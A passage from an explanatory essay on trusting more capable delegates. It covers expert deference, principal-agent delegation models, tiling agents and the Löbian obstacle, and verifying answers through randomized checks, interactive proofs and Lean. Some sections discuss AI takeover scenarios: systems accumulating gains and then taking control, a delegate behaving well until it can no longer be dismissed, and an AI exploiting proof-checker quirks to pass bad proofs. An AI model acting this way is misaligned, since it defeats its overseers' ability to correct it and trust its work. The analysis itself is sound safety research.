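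The colleague must also know whatever she knows. If she has read that the patient is allergic to drug B and he has not, he may make a worse choice than she would. If she can tell him, she should do so before letting him decide.

### Trusting an expert's opinion

A planner can rarely be sure that an expert has all her information and reasons perfectly, so philosophers have looked for conditions that mention only the expert's opinions. In 1984 Bas van Fraassen proposed the *reflection principle* for a person's attitude to her own later beliefs, and others have extended it to experts. If π is the planner's probability and *P* is the expert's, then for any claim *q*,

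$$\pi\big(q\mid P(q)=t\big)=t.$$

If the planner learns only that a forecaster gives rain a probability of 80 per cent, she should give it 80 per cent too, provided she expects rain on 80 per cent of the days when he says 80, on 30 per cent of the days when he says 30, and so on.

*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) points out that the reflection principle fails when an expert is *modest*, meaning less than certain that his own opinion is the one worth adopting. One of its examples has two possible states, which we can take to be a malignant and a benign tumour. The planner thinks they are equally likely. If the tumour is malignant, the scan justifies 90 per cent confidence in malignancy, and if it is benign, the scan justifies only 20 per cent. Scans are hard to interpret, so a radiologist who reaches the justified opinion can't be certain that it is the justified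 one. A planner who learns that the scan justifies 90 per cent confidence can be certain that the tumour is malignant, because the figure for a benign tumour would be 20 per cent. Under the reflection principle, she would be only 90 per cent confident.

She should still let the radiologist choose the treatment, since the radiologist's opinion is closer to the truth than hers in both cases. Dorst and colleagues therefore propose a different test. A person defers to an expert if, in every decision problem, she prefers a choice made with the expert's probabilities to one made with her own. They compare this to giving someone power of attorney.

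They prove that this preference is equivalent to a condition they call *total trust*. Let *X* be any quantity, such as the profit from a project, and let *E(X)* be the expert's estimate of it. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[X\mid E(X)\ge t\big]\ge t.$$

If the planner learns only that the expert expects a profit of at least 10, she should expect at least 10 herself. Suppose she would expect only 8. If the expert then had to choose between the project and a sure payment just below 10, he would take the project whenever he estimated its profit at 10 or more, and in those cases she would prefer the payment.

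Trusting the expert's probabilities on yes-or-no questions is not enough to justify handing him a decision. Dorst and colleagues found a case with three states in which the planner has this kind of trust, even about conditional probabilities, but not total trust. The expert might hold any of three opinions, and with each he would accept a bet that pays 29, −3 or −13, depending on the state. The planner values the same bet at −0.26 and would refuse it.

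Total trust allows the expert to be wrong in ways the planner knows about. *Local Trust* describes a forecaster, Alice, who is somewhat overconfident when she says 75 per cent but still makes better decisions than the planner would. As an illustration, suppose Alice forecasts a 10, 75 or 95 per cent chance of rain equally often, and it rains on none, 70 per cent and all of those days respectively. If the planner must decide whether to delegate before hearing the forecast, she should let Alice choose whether to cancel a picnic. If the planner could hear the forecast first, she would do better still by treating 75 per cent as 70.

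Total trust requires the planner to believe, for every quantity that matters, that a high estimate from the expert justifies a high estimate of her own. She doesn't have to follow the expert's reasoning or match the expert's numbers. For rain, she can base this belief on the expert's record. She can't even state the condition for quantities she has no concept of, because Dorst and colleagues describe both people's opinions using a single list of possible states. Total trust also covers only beliefs. The payoffs in each decision are the planner's own, so the condition doesn't protect her from an expert who is right about everything but has different goals.

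### When the delegate's aims differ

Economists call the planner the *principal*, the delegate the *agent*, and the conflict between them the *principal-agent problem*. Bengt Holmström set out the standard model of delegation around 1980. In a simple version, a company needs a machine for a job, and the capacity the job requires, θ, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Only the purchasing manager can see θ. The company wants a machine of capacity θ, and its loss from a machine of capacity *y* is (*y* − θ)². The manager prefers a larger machine, of capacity θ + *b*, where *b* is his bias.

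If the company decides alone, its best choice is a machine of capacity 1/2, and its expected loss is

$$\int_0^1(\theta-\tfrac12)^2\,d\theta=\tfrac1{12}\approx0.083.$$

If the company lets the manager choose, he overshoots by *b*, so the company loses *b*². It should therefore prefer his choice to its own as long as *b* is below √(1/12), or about 0.289. The company knows so little about the job that it should let the manager decide even if he overshoots by slightly more than a quarter of the range.

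The company can do better by letting him choose any capacity up to a cap of 1 − *b*. The cap has no effect when θ is below 1 − 2*b*, and he overshoots by *b* as before. For larger jobs he buys the largest machine allowed, which is sometimes too large and sometimes too small, but right on average. The expected loss is

$$b^2(1-2b)+\int_{1-2b}^{1}(1-b-\theta)^2\,d\theta=b^2-\tfrac43b^3.$$

| Bias *b* | Company decides alone | Manager chooses freely | Manager chooses up to 1 − *b* |
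|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.075 |

With the right cap, delegation beats deciding alone for any bias below one half. But the company has to know the bias to set that cap. If it sets the cap at 0.9 because it thinks *b* is 0.1, but the bias is really 0.4, it loses about 0.102, which is more than it would lose by deciding alone.

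If the company instead asked the manager what the job requires and chose the machine itself, he would exaggerate, and the company, expecting this, would discount what he said. With a bias of 0.2, the most he can credibly communicate is whether θ is above or below 0.1. The company's expected loss is then about 0.061, which is better than guessing but worse than letting him choose freely. Wouter Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) shows more generally that the principal does better to delegate than to ask for advice unless the conflict of interest is large relative to her uncertainty.

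Dessein also finds that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. A delegate who expects a veto has reason to propose what the principal will approve, so his proposals reveal less of what he knows. The exception matters because people who want a veto over a superintelligence are usually worried about an extreme conflict. Whether delegating is better than taking advice also depends on the kind of decision. *Accept or Reject* finds that both lead to the same outcome when the principal can only approve or reject a project.

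### When the planner does not know the options

So far the company has known what machines exist. *Optimal delegation and information transmission under limited awareness* (Auster and Pavoni, 2024) studies a principal who has never thought of some of the available actions. The agent can tell her about them before she decides which actions to permit, and she can permit only those she can name.

Auster and Pavoni find that a biased manager hides moderate machines near the company's cap and reveals the rest. With a bias of 0.2, a fully informed company would cap machine size at 0.8. If the company has never heard of any machine near that size, the manager does best by hiding every machine between about 0.63 and 0.97. The company must then choose between stopping at 0.63, which is too small for many jobs, and also allowing 0.97, which is larger than it would like. Both are equally far from the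 ideal cap, and in the model the company allows 0.97, so the manager gets a machine that a better-informed company would have refused.

The company's expected loss rises from 0.029 to about 0.036, which is still less than if it had let the agent choose freely and far less than if it had guessed. But the agent has got his way without telling the company anything false. If the company had known about the machine at 0.8, this would not have worked, and in the model he would have revealed everything. So a planner with little time to learn about the options should spend it on those near the limit of what she would allow.

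Auster and Pavoni also collected reports from about 1,400 customers of Italian retail investment firms. The less knowledgeable investors said they had been offered fewer products, which they considered more extreme, as the model predicts. The data are self-reported, so they can't show that advisers were hiding anything.

A principal is worse off listing forbidden actions than permitted ones, because the agent is then free to do whatever she has not thought of and has no reason to tell her about anything. A list of permitted actions avoids this but excludes good options that nobody has mentioned, much as Conitzer's humans could not use an antifungal that the ants would not recognise. The principal could use a catch-all outcome to record her suspicion that such options exist, but putting it on the list would permit everything.

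She could instead let the agent propose new actions after he has seen the job, and approve them one at a time. Auster and Pavoni give conditions under which a clause allowing this always benefits her, if what he disclosed at the start is held fixed. But the clause gives him a reason to disclose less at the start, so that he can propose each option when it suits him. When he proposes a machine, she can infer that he prefers it to those already allowed, but she can't infer anything from the machines he leaves out, because she has never heard of them.

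In this model, the principal fully understands an action as soon as someone describes it. The eleventh-century household did not understand the air conditioner even when it saw the drawing. A planner in that position could not use the approval clause without some other way to judge proposals.

### What these models can say about AI

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson uses this literature to criticise a scenario by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in which AI systems that seek influence gradually gain so much of it that humans lose control. Hanson argues that the scenario does not fit what economists know about agents who fail their principals. Economists measure such failures partly by *agency rents*, the extra an agent gains, above the minimum needed to employ him, because the principal cannot watch him perfectly. Hanson reads Christiano as expecting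 the losses from these failures to become enormous as agents get more capable, and thinks that anyone who expects this should give an argument for it.

Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI*, reply that Christiano's scenario needs only ordinary rents. AI systems could accumulate modest gains for years and then use them to take control, just as an employee could spend his wages on a gun. Principal-agent models estimate how much an agent gains, but don't cover how the agent uses those gains.

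Carlier and Davidson also consider the kind of accident that Bostrom and Yudkowsky fear, in which an AI takes a catastrophic action that its designers never thought of. In nearly all the economic models, this can't happen because the principal knows every action the agent could take. Carlier and Davidson searched for models in which the principal reasons less well than the agent and found only two. They add that results in this field are sensitive to the assumptions, and that most models rely on courts to enforce contracts. Work on optimal delegation has a similar gap, since it shows which actions to permit but assumes that the agent can't take any others. That assumption may not hold when people try to confine a powerful AI.

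They doubted that adding unawareness to the models would help. The economists they consulted thought such models' conclusions followed too directly from the assumptions to teach anyone much. Hanson replied in the comments that the same is true of supply and demand, which is still a useful model. He added that ordinary principals are unaware of many things, so a theory that left this out should already be failing to explain ordinary cases.

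Auster and Pavoni's paper, published four years later, supports Hanson on the narrower point. Its result, that a biased agent would reveal the extreme options and hide the moderate ones, is not obvious in advance, and a planner can use it to decide what to find out first. Others are also more hopeful about the economics. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, suggest that research on contracts that cannot cover every contingency offers a useful framework for alignment. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) goes further and argues that economists had already defined some of the behaviour that AI researchers now call scheming, in which a system secretly pursues goals of its own.

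But Carlier and Davidson's main objection still stands. A planner can use a model to work out how to respond to a delegate with a given bias and given options, but she has to learn the bias and options some other way. With a new and very capable AI, those are the things she is least sure of.

### Whether authority should follow ability

A planner might refuse to give her delegate the final say even if she knew that it was wiser and shared her aims. Plato argues in the *Republic* that those who know best should rule, and compares a city to a ship, where the person who understands navigation should steer. Bostrom's case for leaving much of the choice of values to a superintelligence has the same form. The political philosopher David Estlund calls this form of argument the expert/boss fallacy, because someone can know better than others without having the right to command them.

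The theorems about information and trust can't settle this disagreement because they take the planner's utilities as given. If she cares only about outcomes, she should let the better judge choose. If she also cares about making the decision herself, she can reasonably keep it and accept a somewhat worse result, as most people would when choosing whom to marry. But she gives up more by keeping it as the difference in ability grows.

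In *Superintelligent Software Engineering*, Gholinejad (2026) considers software written by agents that outperform human engineers. He holds that people should keep the same authority over decisions as AI systems become more capable, and that only the effort of exercising it should fall. Decisions about a project involve trade-offs between cost, risk and obligations to users, and the project's owners have to answer for them. An agent might predict the consequences better than any engineer and still not be entitled to decide. Gholinejad labels this an opinion, and the paper presents his own software tool without measuring whether it works.

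Gholinejad suggests how people could keep such authority when, say, the agents make 500 changes a day and reviewers can read only 50. People would approve the decisions and the agreements between teams, which are short and few, and automatic checks would compare every change with them. This seems workable if people can understand the decisions. Otherwise, the agent chooses which options to present and how to describe them, and Auster and Pavoni's example shows that this can give a manager a lot of influence even when the employer makes all the rules.

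Article 14 of the EU's AI Act also requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can override their output or stop them. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, object that this presupposes control that is hard to establish over AI agents. An automatic shutdown works only if someone can specify in advance what should trigger it, and undoing an agent's actions requires a safe earlier state to return to. They also point out that close supervision removes much of the benefit of an agent that can work on its own.

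A planner who cares only about outcomes still has a reason to keep some authority, because she may be wrong about the delegate. Suppose a good delegate would improve on her own decisions by 1 unit a year, a bad one would do worse than her by 30 units a year, and there is a 5 per cent chance that hers is bad. Handing over her decisions irrevocably for ten years has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 300 = −5.5. If she can dismiss a bad delegate after the first year, the expected value is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 30 = 8. The delegate can still make every decision while she keeps the power to dismiss it, so she gives up little of its ability and avoids some of the trouble with a veto on each proposal.

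The power to dismiss a delegate protects a planner only if she can tell within a year that the delegate is bad, and if it cannot prevent her from dismissing it. A capable delegate with aims of its own might behave well until it was too late to dismiss it. A planner who expects to lose the power of dismissal needs to establish beforehand that the delegate is trustworthy, if possible by proof.

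## Proving that a stronger successor can be trusted

Most work on proving a delegate trustworthy is about an agent that builds its own replacement or rewrites its own program. This setup makes the problem easier in one way, because the agent can give its successor the same goal. But the successor is more intelligent, so the agent has to approve it without knowing exactly what it will do.

In *Vingean reflection*, Yudkowsky (2016) gives that name to reasoning about a mind whose exact outputs one can't predict, especially a mind much like one's own. Deep Blue's programmers reasoned this way about their program, and a chess player reasons this way about herself when she decides to think for another minute. She can't know what she will think, but she wouldn't bother if she expected to spend the minute trying to lose.

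Since the agent can't list what its successor will do, it has to prove that any action the successor takes will be acceptable.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) treats this as part of a larger problem called *robust delegation*. Each agent has all the power in a different sense, the first because it decides what to build and the successor because it is far more intelligent. Even a willing successor has to learn the goals of a creator that is "stupid, manipulable, and not even using the right ontology". It must also let that creator correct it, a property called *corrigibility*. Attempts to prove a successor safe usually set these two difficulties aside by assuming that both agents can state the goal in the same formal language.

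### The Löbian obstacle

James Payor's *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) uses a simple program to explain the main difficulty. The program is asked either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts another program, whose code it is given, as its successor. The designer wants the program and every later program in any chain of successors to take the chocolate. A program is *good* if it takes the chocolate and accepts only good successors.

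The natural design, which we can call Bot, always takes the chocolate. It accepts a program *Y* exactly when it finds a proof that *Y* is good in some theory *T*, such as the standard axioms of arithmetic. We write □*P* for "*T* proves *P*". To accept an exact copy of itself, Bot needs a proof that Bot is good:

1. Bot takes the chocolate, so it is good if every successor it accepts is good.
2. Bot accepts *Y* exactly when □(*Y* is good).
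3. So *T* has to prove, for every *Y*, that □(*Y* is good) → *Y* is good.

The third line looks harmless, since it means only that the theory's proofs about good programs are correct. But in 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved that a theory can show this about a statement *P* only if it already proves *P*:

$$\Box(\Box P\to P)\to\Box P.$$

To see why, suppose that *T* proves □*P* → *P*, and add "not *P*" to *T* as a new axiom. The enlarged theory proves that *T* does not prove *P*. But if *T* does not prove *P*, adding "not *P*" cannot produce a contradiction, so the enlarged theory has proved its own consistency. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent theory can do this if it contains basic arithmetic and a program can list its axioms. The enlarged theory must therefore be inconsistent, so *T* already proves *P*.

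Let *Y* be a program that refuses chocolate. If *T* proves the third line, Löb's theorem implies that *T* proves *Y* is good. But *T* also proves that *Y* is not good, because *Y* refuses the chocolate, so *T* is inconsistent. A Bot with a consistent theory therefore can't prove itself good, and it turns down an exact copy of itself, even though the copy would have been safe if everything *T* proves is true.

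Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this the *Löbian obstacle* in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013). They were looking for *tiling agents*, which approve building very similar agents with similar goals, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor.

An agent can still approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let *T*₁ be *T*₀ with the added axioms that whatever *T*₀ proves is true, let *T*₂ add the same kind of axioms about *T*₁, and so on. An agent that uses *T*₂ can approve one that uses *T*₁, which can approve one that uses *T*₀. The agent that uses *T*₀ can't approve any successor of this kind. An agent that starts with *T*₁₀₀ therefore gets a hundred replacements. Each may think faster than the one before, but it has fewer axioms to reason from, so this is an undesirable form of self-improvement.

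### Putting a task off forever

One might try to avoid the obstacle by letting an agent trust its later self without limit. Yudkowsky's *procrastination paradox* shows what goes wrong. Suppose an agent has to make sure that someone presses a button at least once, on any day, and that it waits whenever it can prove that waiting will not prevent this. On Monday it reasons as follows:

1. On Tuesday it will either press the button or wait.
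2. If it presses the button, it has done the task.
3. If it waits, it will have proved that someone will press the button later, and whatever it proves is true.
4. The button therefore gets pressed either way, so it can wait today.

On Tuesday it reasons in the same way about Wednesday, and it never presses the button. Each day it has proved something false.

A deadline prevents this. If the agent must press the button by Friday, it can't put this off any longer once Friday comes, so on Thursday it has a good reason to trust its later self. Without a deadline, the agent relies each day on a later self that will have no better reason for confidence than it has now. In the same way, a line of clerks could pass along a faulty form if each one signed it expecting the next to check it.

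### Repairs for agents that use proofs

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found ways for proof-based agents to keep their theories from weakening. One uses an endless sequence of theories in which theory *n* includes the axiom that theory *n* + 1 is right, unless the number *n* encodes a proof that ordinary set theory contradicts itself. If set theory is consistent, no number encodes such a proof, and the agents never run out of successors. The theories can't prove that the sequence never ends, which keeps them consistent. But an agent that uses them may still put off pressing the button forever, since a consistent theory can prove false statements. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff considered the puzzle only partly solved and left open how a self-modifying agent that reasons with probabilities should make decisions.

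Benja Fallenstein's repair, *parametric polymorphism*, gives every agent in the chain the same theory, which contains a symbol κ for some unspecified whole number. In the chocolate example, each agent has to prove only that the next κ programs, starting with its successor, will take the chocolate. If the successor proves this about the programs that follow it, the agent can infer that the first κ − 1 of them will take the chocolate. The successor takes it too, which makes κ programs, so the agent can approve an exact copy of itself. Since κ could be any number, the guarantee covers chains of every length. However, an agent can't fully trust its successor's proofs on other subjects. If the successor proves a theorem about prime numbers, the agent may believe it only on the assumption that κ is at least 1, which the theory does not prove.

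Payor changes the definition of a good program instead. Under his definition, a good program takes the chocolate, and for each successor it accepts there is a *proof* that the successor is good in the same sense. To accept its own copy, Bot now needs only

$$\Box(Y\text{ is good})\to\Box(Y\text{ is good}),$$

which is trivial. If the theory's proofs are in fact correct, every program in the chain still takes the chocolate. Payor says the idea is at least 13 years old, and he calls it brittle. For example, Bot would reject a program that accepts successors when it finds a proof that a proof of their goodness exists. To accept it, Bot would have to know that whenever *T* proves that a proof exists, the proof really does exist, and that is again the kind of trust Löb's theorem forbids.

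Fallenstein and Soares, in *Vingean Reflection* (2015), reviewed this line of work and asked how an agent could reason reliably about its future versions, even if they were far more intelligent. They thought real agents were unlikely to base all their behaviour on formal proofs. They studied proof-based agents anyway, as the best formal model available, because the usual expected-utility models assume that an agent can work out its successor's actions in detail.

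### From proofs to probabilities

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. An agent can be 99.9 per cent sure of its successor's conclusions without claiming that they must all be true. But *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) notes that Armstrong did not show when such an agent would trust its successor.

Researchers at MIRI first had to find a consistent way for a probabilistic agent to have beliefs about itself. They invented *reflective oracles*, hypothetical devices that let a computation look up the output of any computation, including its own. Demski's *Seeking Collaborators* (2024) objects that an agent with such a device can trust its successor only because it foresees everything the successor will do, when the problem was how to trust a successor without that foresight.

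*Logical Induction*, a 2016 paper by Scott Garrabrant and four co-authors, comes closer. It gives a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. The method treats each probability as a price in an imaginary market where simple programs bet on which statements are true, and it sets the prices so that no program that runs in a reasonable time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

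One of their theorems concerns self-trust. Leaving out a technical refinement, it states that

$$P_{\text{now}}\big(X\mid P_{\text{later}}(X)\ge p\big)\gtrsim p,$$

where ≳ means that any shortfall disappears as the reasoner keeps running. If it learns only that it will later give a conjecture at least 90 per cent, it should give the conjecture about 90 per cent already. The condition has the same form as total trust, with the later self as the expert. The reasoner does not need to know what it will discover in the meantime, so this is Vingean reflection about beliefs.

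However, the guarantee is much weaker than a proof that the successor is safe. It holds only in the limit, and Payor points out that the reasoner's beliefs can go badly wrong for any finite length of time. Like the learner who ends up with the right rule without knowing it, the reasoner can't tell when it has become reliable. The theorem also covers only the later self's beliefs, not its actions. Nobody could run the method on a problem of realistic size.

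### What Demski and colleagues proved in 2025

Extending such results to actions requires asking when an agent would leave its later self unmodified. Demski and colleagues define an agent as trusting another if it would not prefer to modify the other given the chance. A set of properties *tiles* if agents with those properties do not want to change them.

Many standard decision theories fail this test. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, he pays the agent $100, but only if he predicts that the agent would have paid after heads. Before the toss, an agent that would pay can expect to gain 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. But after heads, an agent that considers only its present situation will refuse, because paying would just lose it $10. Before the toss, such an agent would therefore want to rewrite itself into one that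 pays.

An agent that follows *updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, does whatever it would have wanted to commit to before it learned what situation it was in. It pays the $10 and has no reason to rewrite itself. If it chooses its responses to all possible situations at once, the proof that it tiles is short. Rewriting itself would produce behaviour that it could have chosen anyway, so rewriting can't be better. The proof assumes that an agent's rewards and punishments depend on what it does, not on how it thinks. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because the agent makes every decision at the start and has no later decisions to trust.

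They then consider an agent that decides about one situation at a time, without knowing what it will do in the others. Such an agent can end up with less than it could have had. Suppose it has to press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that it presses red on the other occasion, red is worth 0.8 × $5 = $4 and green only 0.2 × $10 = $2. It therefore presses red, although it would gladly have rewritten itself to always press green.

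Demski and colleagues rule out such cases by assumption. They also assume that each rewrite changes only one response, and that the agent knows its own decision rule but not what the rule will recommend. Under these assumptions, they show that the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. The result concerns trust in decisions the agent can't foresee, and it doesn't require ever weaker theories.

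It is harder to accept another of their assumptions, that the agent's estimate of how good its later choice will be is at least as high as if it already knew the best choice. They compare this to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing which move it is, and admit that it comes close to violating Vinge's principle.

Demski and colleagues call their results mathematical sketches. They expect to relax the limit on rewriting but not remove it, because an agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was good. At any finite time, it will have seen only some of the consequences.

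*Tiling Without Omniscience*, an unreviewed draft, claims to weaken the assumption about later choices. If the agent's estimate is too low by ε, its preference for rewriting itself is at most ε, and on average this error shrinks to zero as the agent learns. But the version that assumes least about the environment requires the agent to keep trying every combination of actions forever, which a planner with only one attempt can't do.

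Progress has been slow partly because few people work on the problem. Demski wrote in *Seeking Collaborators* that he knew of nobody else still working on tiling, and that the results were a long way from being useful as practical advice. According to a more recent description of his research by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, he is moving from decision theory towards a question closer to the planner's. He now models human scientific and philosophical progress as one logical inductor and AI progress as another, and asks when the first should trust the second.

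### Agents that do not use proofs

People and today's trained AI systems rarely act on formal proofs, so one can object that the Löbian obstacle is a problem for a kind of agent nobody is building. Demski himself has lost interest in the approach based on Löb's theorem because he expects probabilistic results to be strong enough.

Proof-based agents also have quirks that make them a doubtful guide to other agents. Demski and Garrabrant describe one that can take either $5 or $10. A sensible person would take the $10. This agent searches for proofs about what each choice would bring, and takes the $5 if it finds a proof that this is the better choice. Given enough time, it proves that if it takes the $10 it will get nothing, so it takes the $5. The proof is valid because the agent does not take the $10, and in logic an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false. Löb's theorem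 implies that the agent will find this proof.

There is still a reason to want something as strong as proof. An agent that rewrites itself a million times, with a one-in-a-million chance of a disastrous mistake each time, has about a 63 per cent chance of making at least one. It could keep the total risk below 2 per cent by accepting a 1 per cent risk the first time and halving the risk each time after that. But it would soon have to be sure that its estimates of extremely small risks were right. When a reader suggested to Payor that the risks could shrink in this way, Payor replied that one also needs some reason to trust the probabilities themselves.

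Defenders of the research say the obstacle reveals a general difficulty in trusting one's own kind of reasoning. This seems partly right. Löb's theorem rules out a proof that all of one's proofs are correct, but hardly anyone needs such a proof. An engineer trusts her arithmetic because colleagues have checked it and her bridges have stayed up. Yet the 2025 theorem, which uses probabilities instead of proofs, also has to assume that the agent judges its later choices accurately. In both cases, an agent that reasons only about itself has to take some of its own reliability for granted.

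The procrastination paradox doesn't depend on formal logic, so it applies more widely. A person may put off saving for retirement every year because he is sure he will start next year. He has neither a deadline nor a record of keeping such promises, either of which would make his confidence reasonable.

A human planner who wants to trust an AI system is in a worse position than any of these agents. Demski and colleagues assume that an agent knows its successor's decision rule, because both use the same one. Developers of trained systems don't know what rules their systems follow, and Demski warns that a system nobody understands may contain parts that pursue their own goals. A proof would also cover only the property someone had stated. For now, a planner can't expect a proof that a more capable AI is trustworthy, though she may be able to check its answers.

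## Checking an answer one could not have found

Few people could quickly find two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,633, but anyone given 89 and 97 can check them with one multiplication. A planner with a much more capable delegate would like all the delegate's answers to be this easy to check. She could then reject the wrong ones without trusting the delegate or knowing how it found the right ones.

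### Freivalds' test

Sometimes the only obvious way to check an answer is to do the work again, as with multiplying two matrices (tables of numbers). If *A* and *B* each have *n* rows and *n* columns, their product has *n*² entries. The schoolbook method takes *n* multiplications for each entry, or *n*³ in total. Checking a delegate's answer *C* by recomputing the product this way would take the same number.

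In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a much cheaper test. The planner tosses a coin *n* times and writes the results as a column *r* of zeros and ones. She multiplies *B* by *r*, multiplies *A* by the result, and sees whether

$$A(Br)=Cr.$$

Multiplying a matrix by a column takes only *n*² multiplications, so the whole test takes 3*n*². Suppose the delegate gets one entry wrong in this product, writing 51 where the correct number is 50:

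$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&51\end{pmatrix}.$$

If the coins give *r* = (1, 0), both sides equal (19, 43) and the mistake goes undetected. If they give (0, 1), the left side is (22, 50) and the right side is (22, 51), so the planner knows that *C* is wrong. Two of the four possible columns, (0, 1) and (1, 1), expose the mistake.

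A wrong product has at most a 1/2 chance of passing one test. Let *D* be the difference *AB* − *C*. If *C* is wrong, *D* has a nonzero entry *d*, and one coin toss decides whether *d* counts towards the sum for its row. However the other coins fall, that toss changes the sum by *d*, so at most one of its two results can make the sum zero, as passing requires. The chance of passing twenty independent tests is therefore at most 1/2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576.

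With 1,000 rows, twenty tests take 60 million multiplications, and the schoolbook method takes a billion. Faster methods exist, and Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that OpenAI claims to have proved that the best possible method would take roughly *n*^2.25 steps for large *n* × *n* matrices. If that is right, finding a product must take more steps than testing one once the matrices are large enough.

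The calculation does not depend on the delegate's intelligence. The planner's random choice protects her, as in rock-paper-scissors, and a superintelligence that could not foresee or influence the coin tosses would be no better than a careless student at getting a wrong product past her. But if she used the same column every time and the delegate found out, it could easily write a wrong product that passed.

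### Questioning an unlimited prover

In Freivalds' test, the delegate gives one answer and the planner checks it alone. In the 1980s, Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff studied what a checker could do by asking further questions. In an *interactive proof*, a *prover* with unlimited computing power tries to convince a *verifier* that a claim is true. The verifier can toss coins, but can take only a number of steps that grows modestly with the length of the claim. An honest prover must have a high probability of convincing the verifier of a true claim, and no prover may have more than a small chance of convincing the verifier of a false one.

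A method by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan shows why questions help. Suppose a prover has to add up the values of *g*(*x*, *y*) = *xy* + *x* over the four cases where *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1. The true total is 3, but the prover claims 4.

1. The verifier asks for a formula in *x* that gives the total over both values of *y*. The true formula is 3*x*, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 3, which would expose the lie. The prover sends 4*x* instead.
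2. The verifier picks a number at random, say 10, and puts it in place of *x*. The prover's formula gives 40, so it must now defend the claim that *g*(10, 0) + *g*(10, 1) = 40. The true total is 30.
3. The prover sends a formula in *y* whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 40, say 20*y* + 10. The verifier picks 7 at random. The formula gives 150, but she works out for herself that *g*(10, 7) = 80, and rejects the claim.

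Each lie forces the prover to tell another, unless the verifier happens to pick a number where the false formula agrees with the true one. Both formulas are straight lines, so they agree at one number at most. With 30 variables, the sum has more than a billion terms, but the verifier asks only 30 questions and calculates *g* once.

Adi Shamir extended this method in 1990 to prove that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of questions that an interactive proof can settle, and PSPACE is the class that a computer could settle with a modest amount of memory, however long it took. PSPACE includes the question of who can force a win in many board games, provided the games cannot last too long. In the strong form of cognitive uncontainability, the planner could not recognise a winning strategy if she saw it, but a prover could still convince her that White has one.

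But she would not learn how to play it. She would also have to state the question exactly and carry out every check correctly. And the prover might need longer than the age of the universe to work out honest answers, so the theorem does not show which questions a real AI could help her settle.

### What a proof assistant checks

A mathematical prover can also write out its whole argument so that a program can check it. The computer scientist Leonardo de Moura created Lean, the best-known program for this, as a debugging tool and released it publicly in 2013. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), the mathematician Peter Scholze asked Lean's users in 2021 to check a complicated new proof of his.

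Someone states a theorem in Lean's language and supplies a proof, which they can find using any software. Lean breaks the proof into elementary steps, and a small program called the *kernel* checks that each step follows by fixed rules from axioms and earlier results. If the software that found the proof made a mistake, the kernel should reject the proof. To accept the theorem, a reader has to trust the kernel and understand the statement, including every definition in it, but does not have to follow the proof or trust whoever wrote it.

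A machine-checked proof can still be wrong. In a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) warns that each extra axiom makes a proof much harder to trust, and that an AI might exploit quirks in Lean to make a bad proof look valid. The kernel can have faults too. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* describes a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, that got past both the kernel and Nanoda, a separately written checker.

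### The manuscripts of October 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promised Lean versions of many of the proofs, along with ten summaries of the model's reasoning. The release contained 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*. OpenAI withdrew three of them within a day because a sign error ruined an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 more.

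Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and claimed complete solutions to 63 per cent of the 372. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42 per cent of the results. But four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems.

For the other results, people had to read the manuscripts. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or repairable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said that if a stranger had emailed him some of these texts, he would probably have deleted them. Superinteressante's *Matematicalipse”?* reprints an article in which a mathematician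 at Monash University describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems among those solved. The colleague could make so little sense of the manuscript that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

A Lean proof of the same result would have shown him that it was true, but he would probably have been no closer to understanding why, and so no better able to adapt the argument to another problem.

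### How far outsiders have confirmed the results

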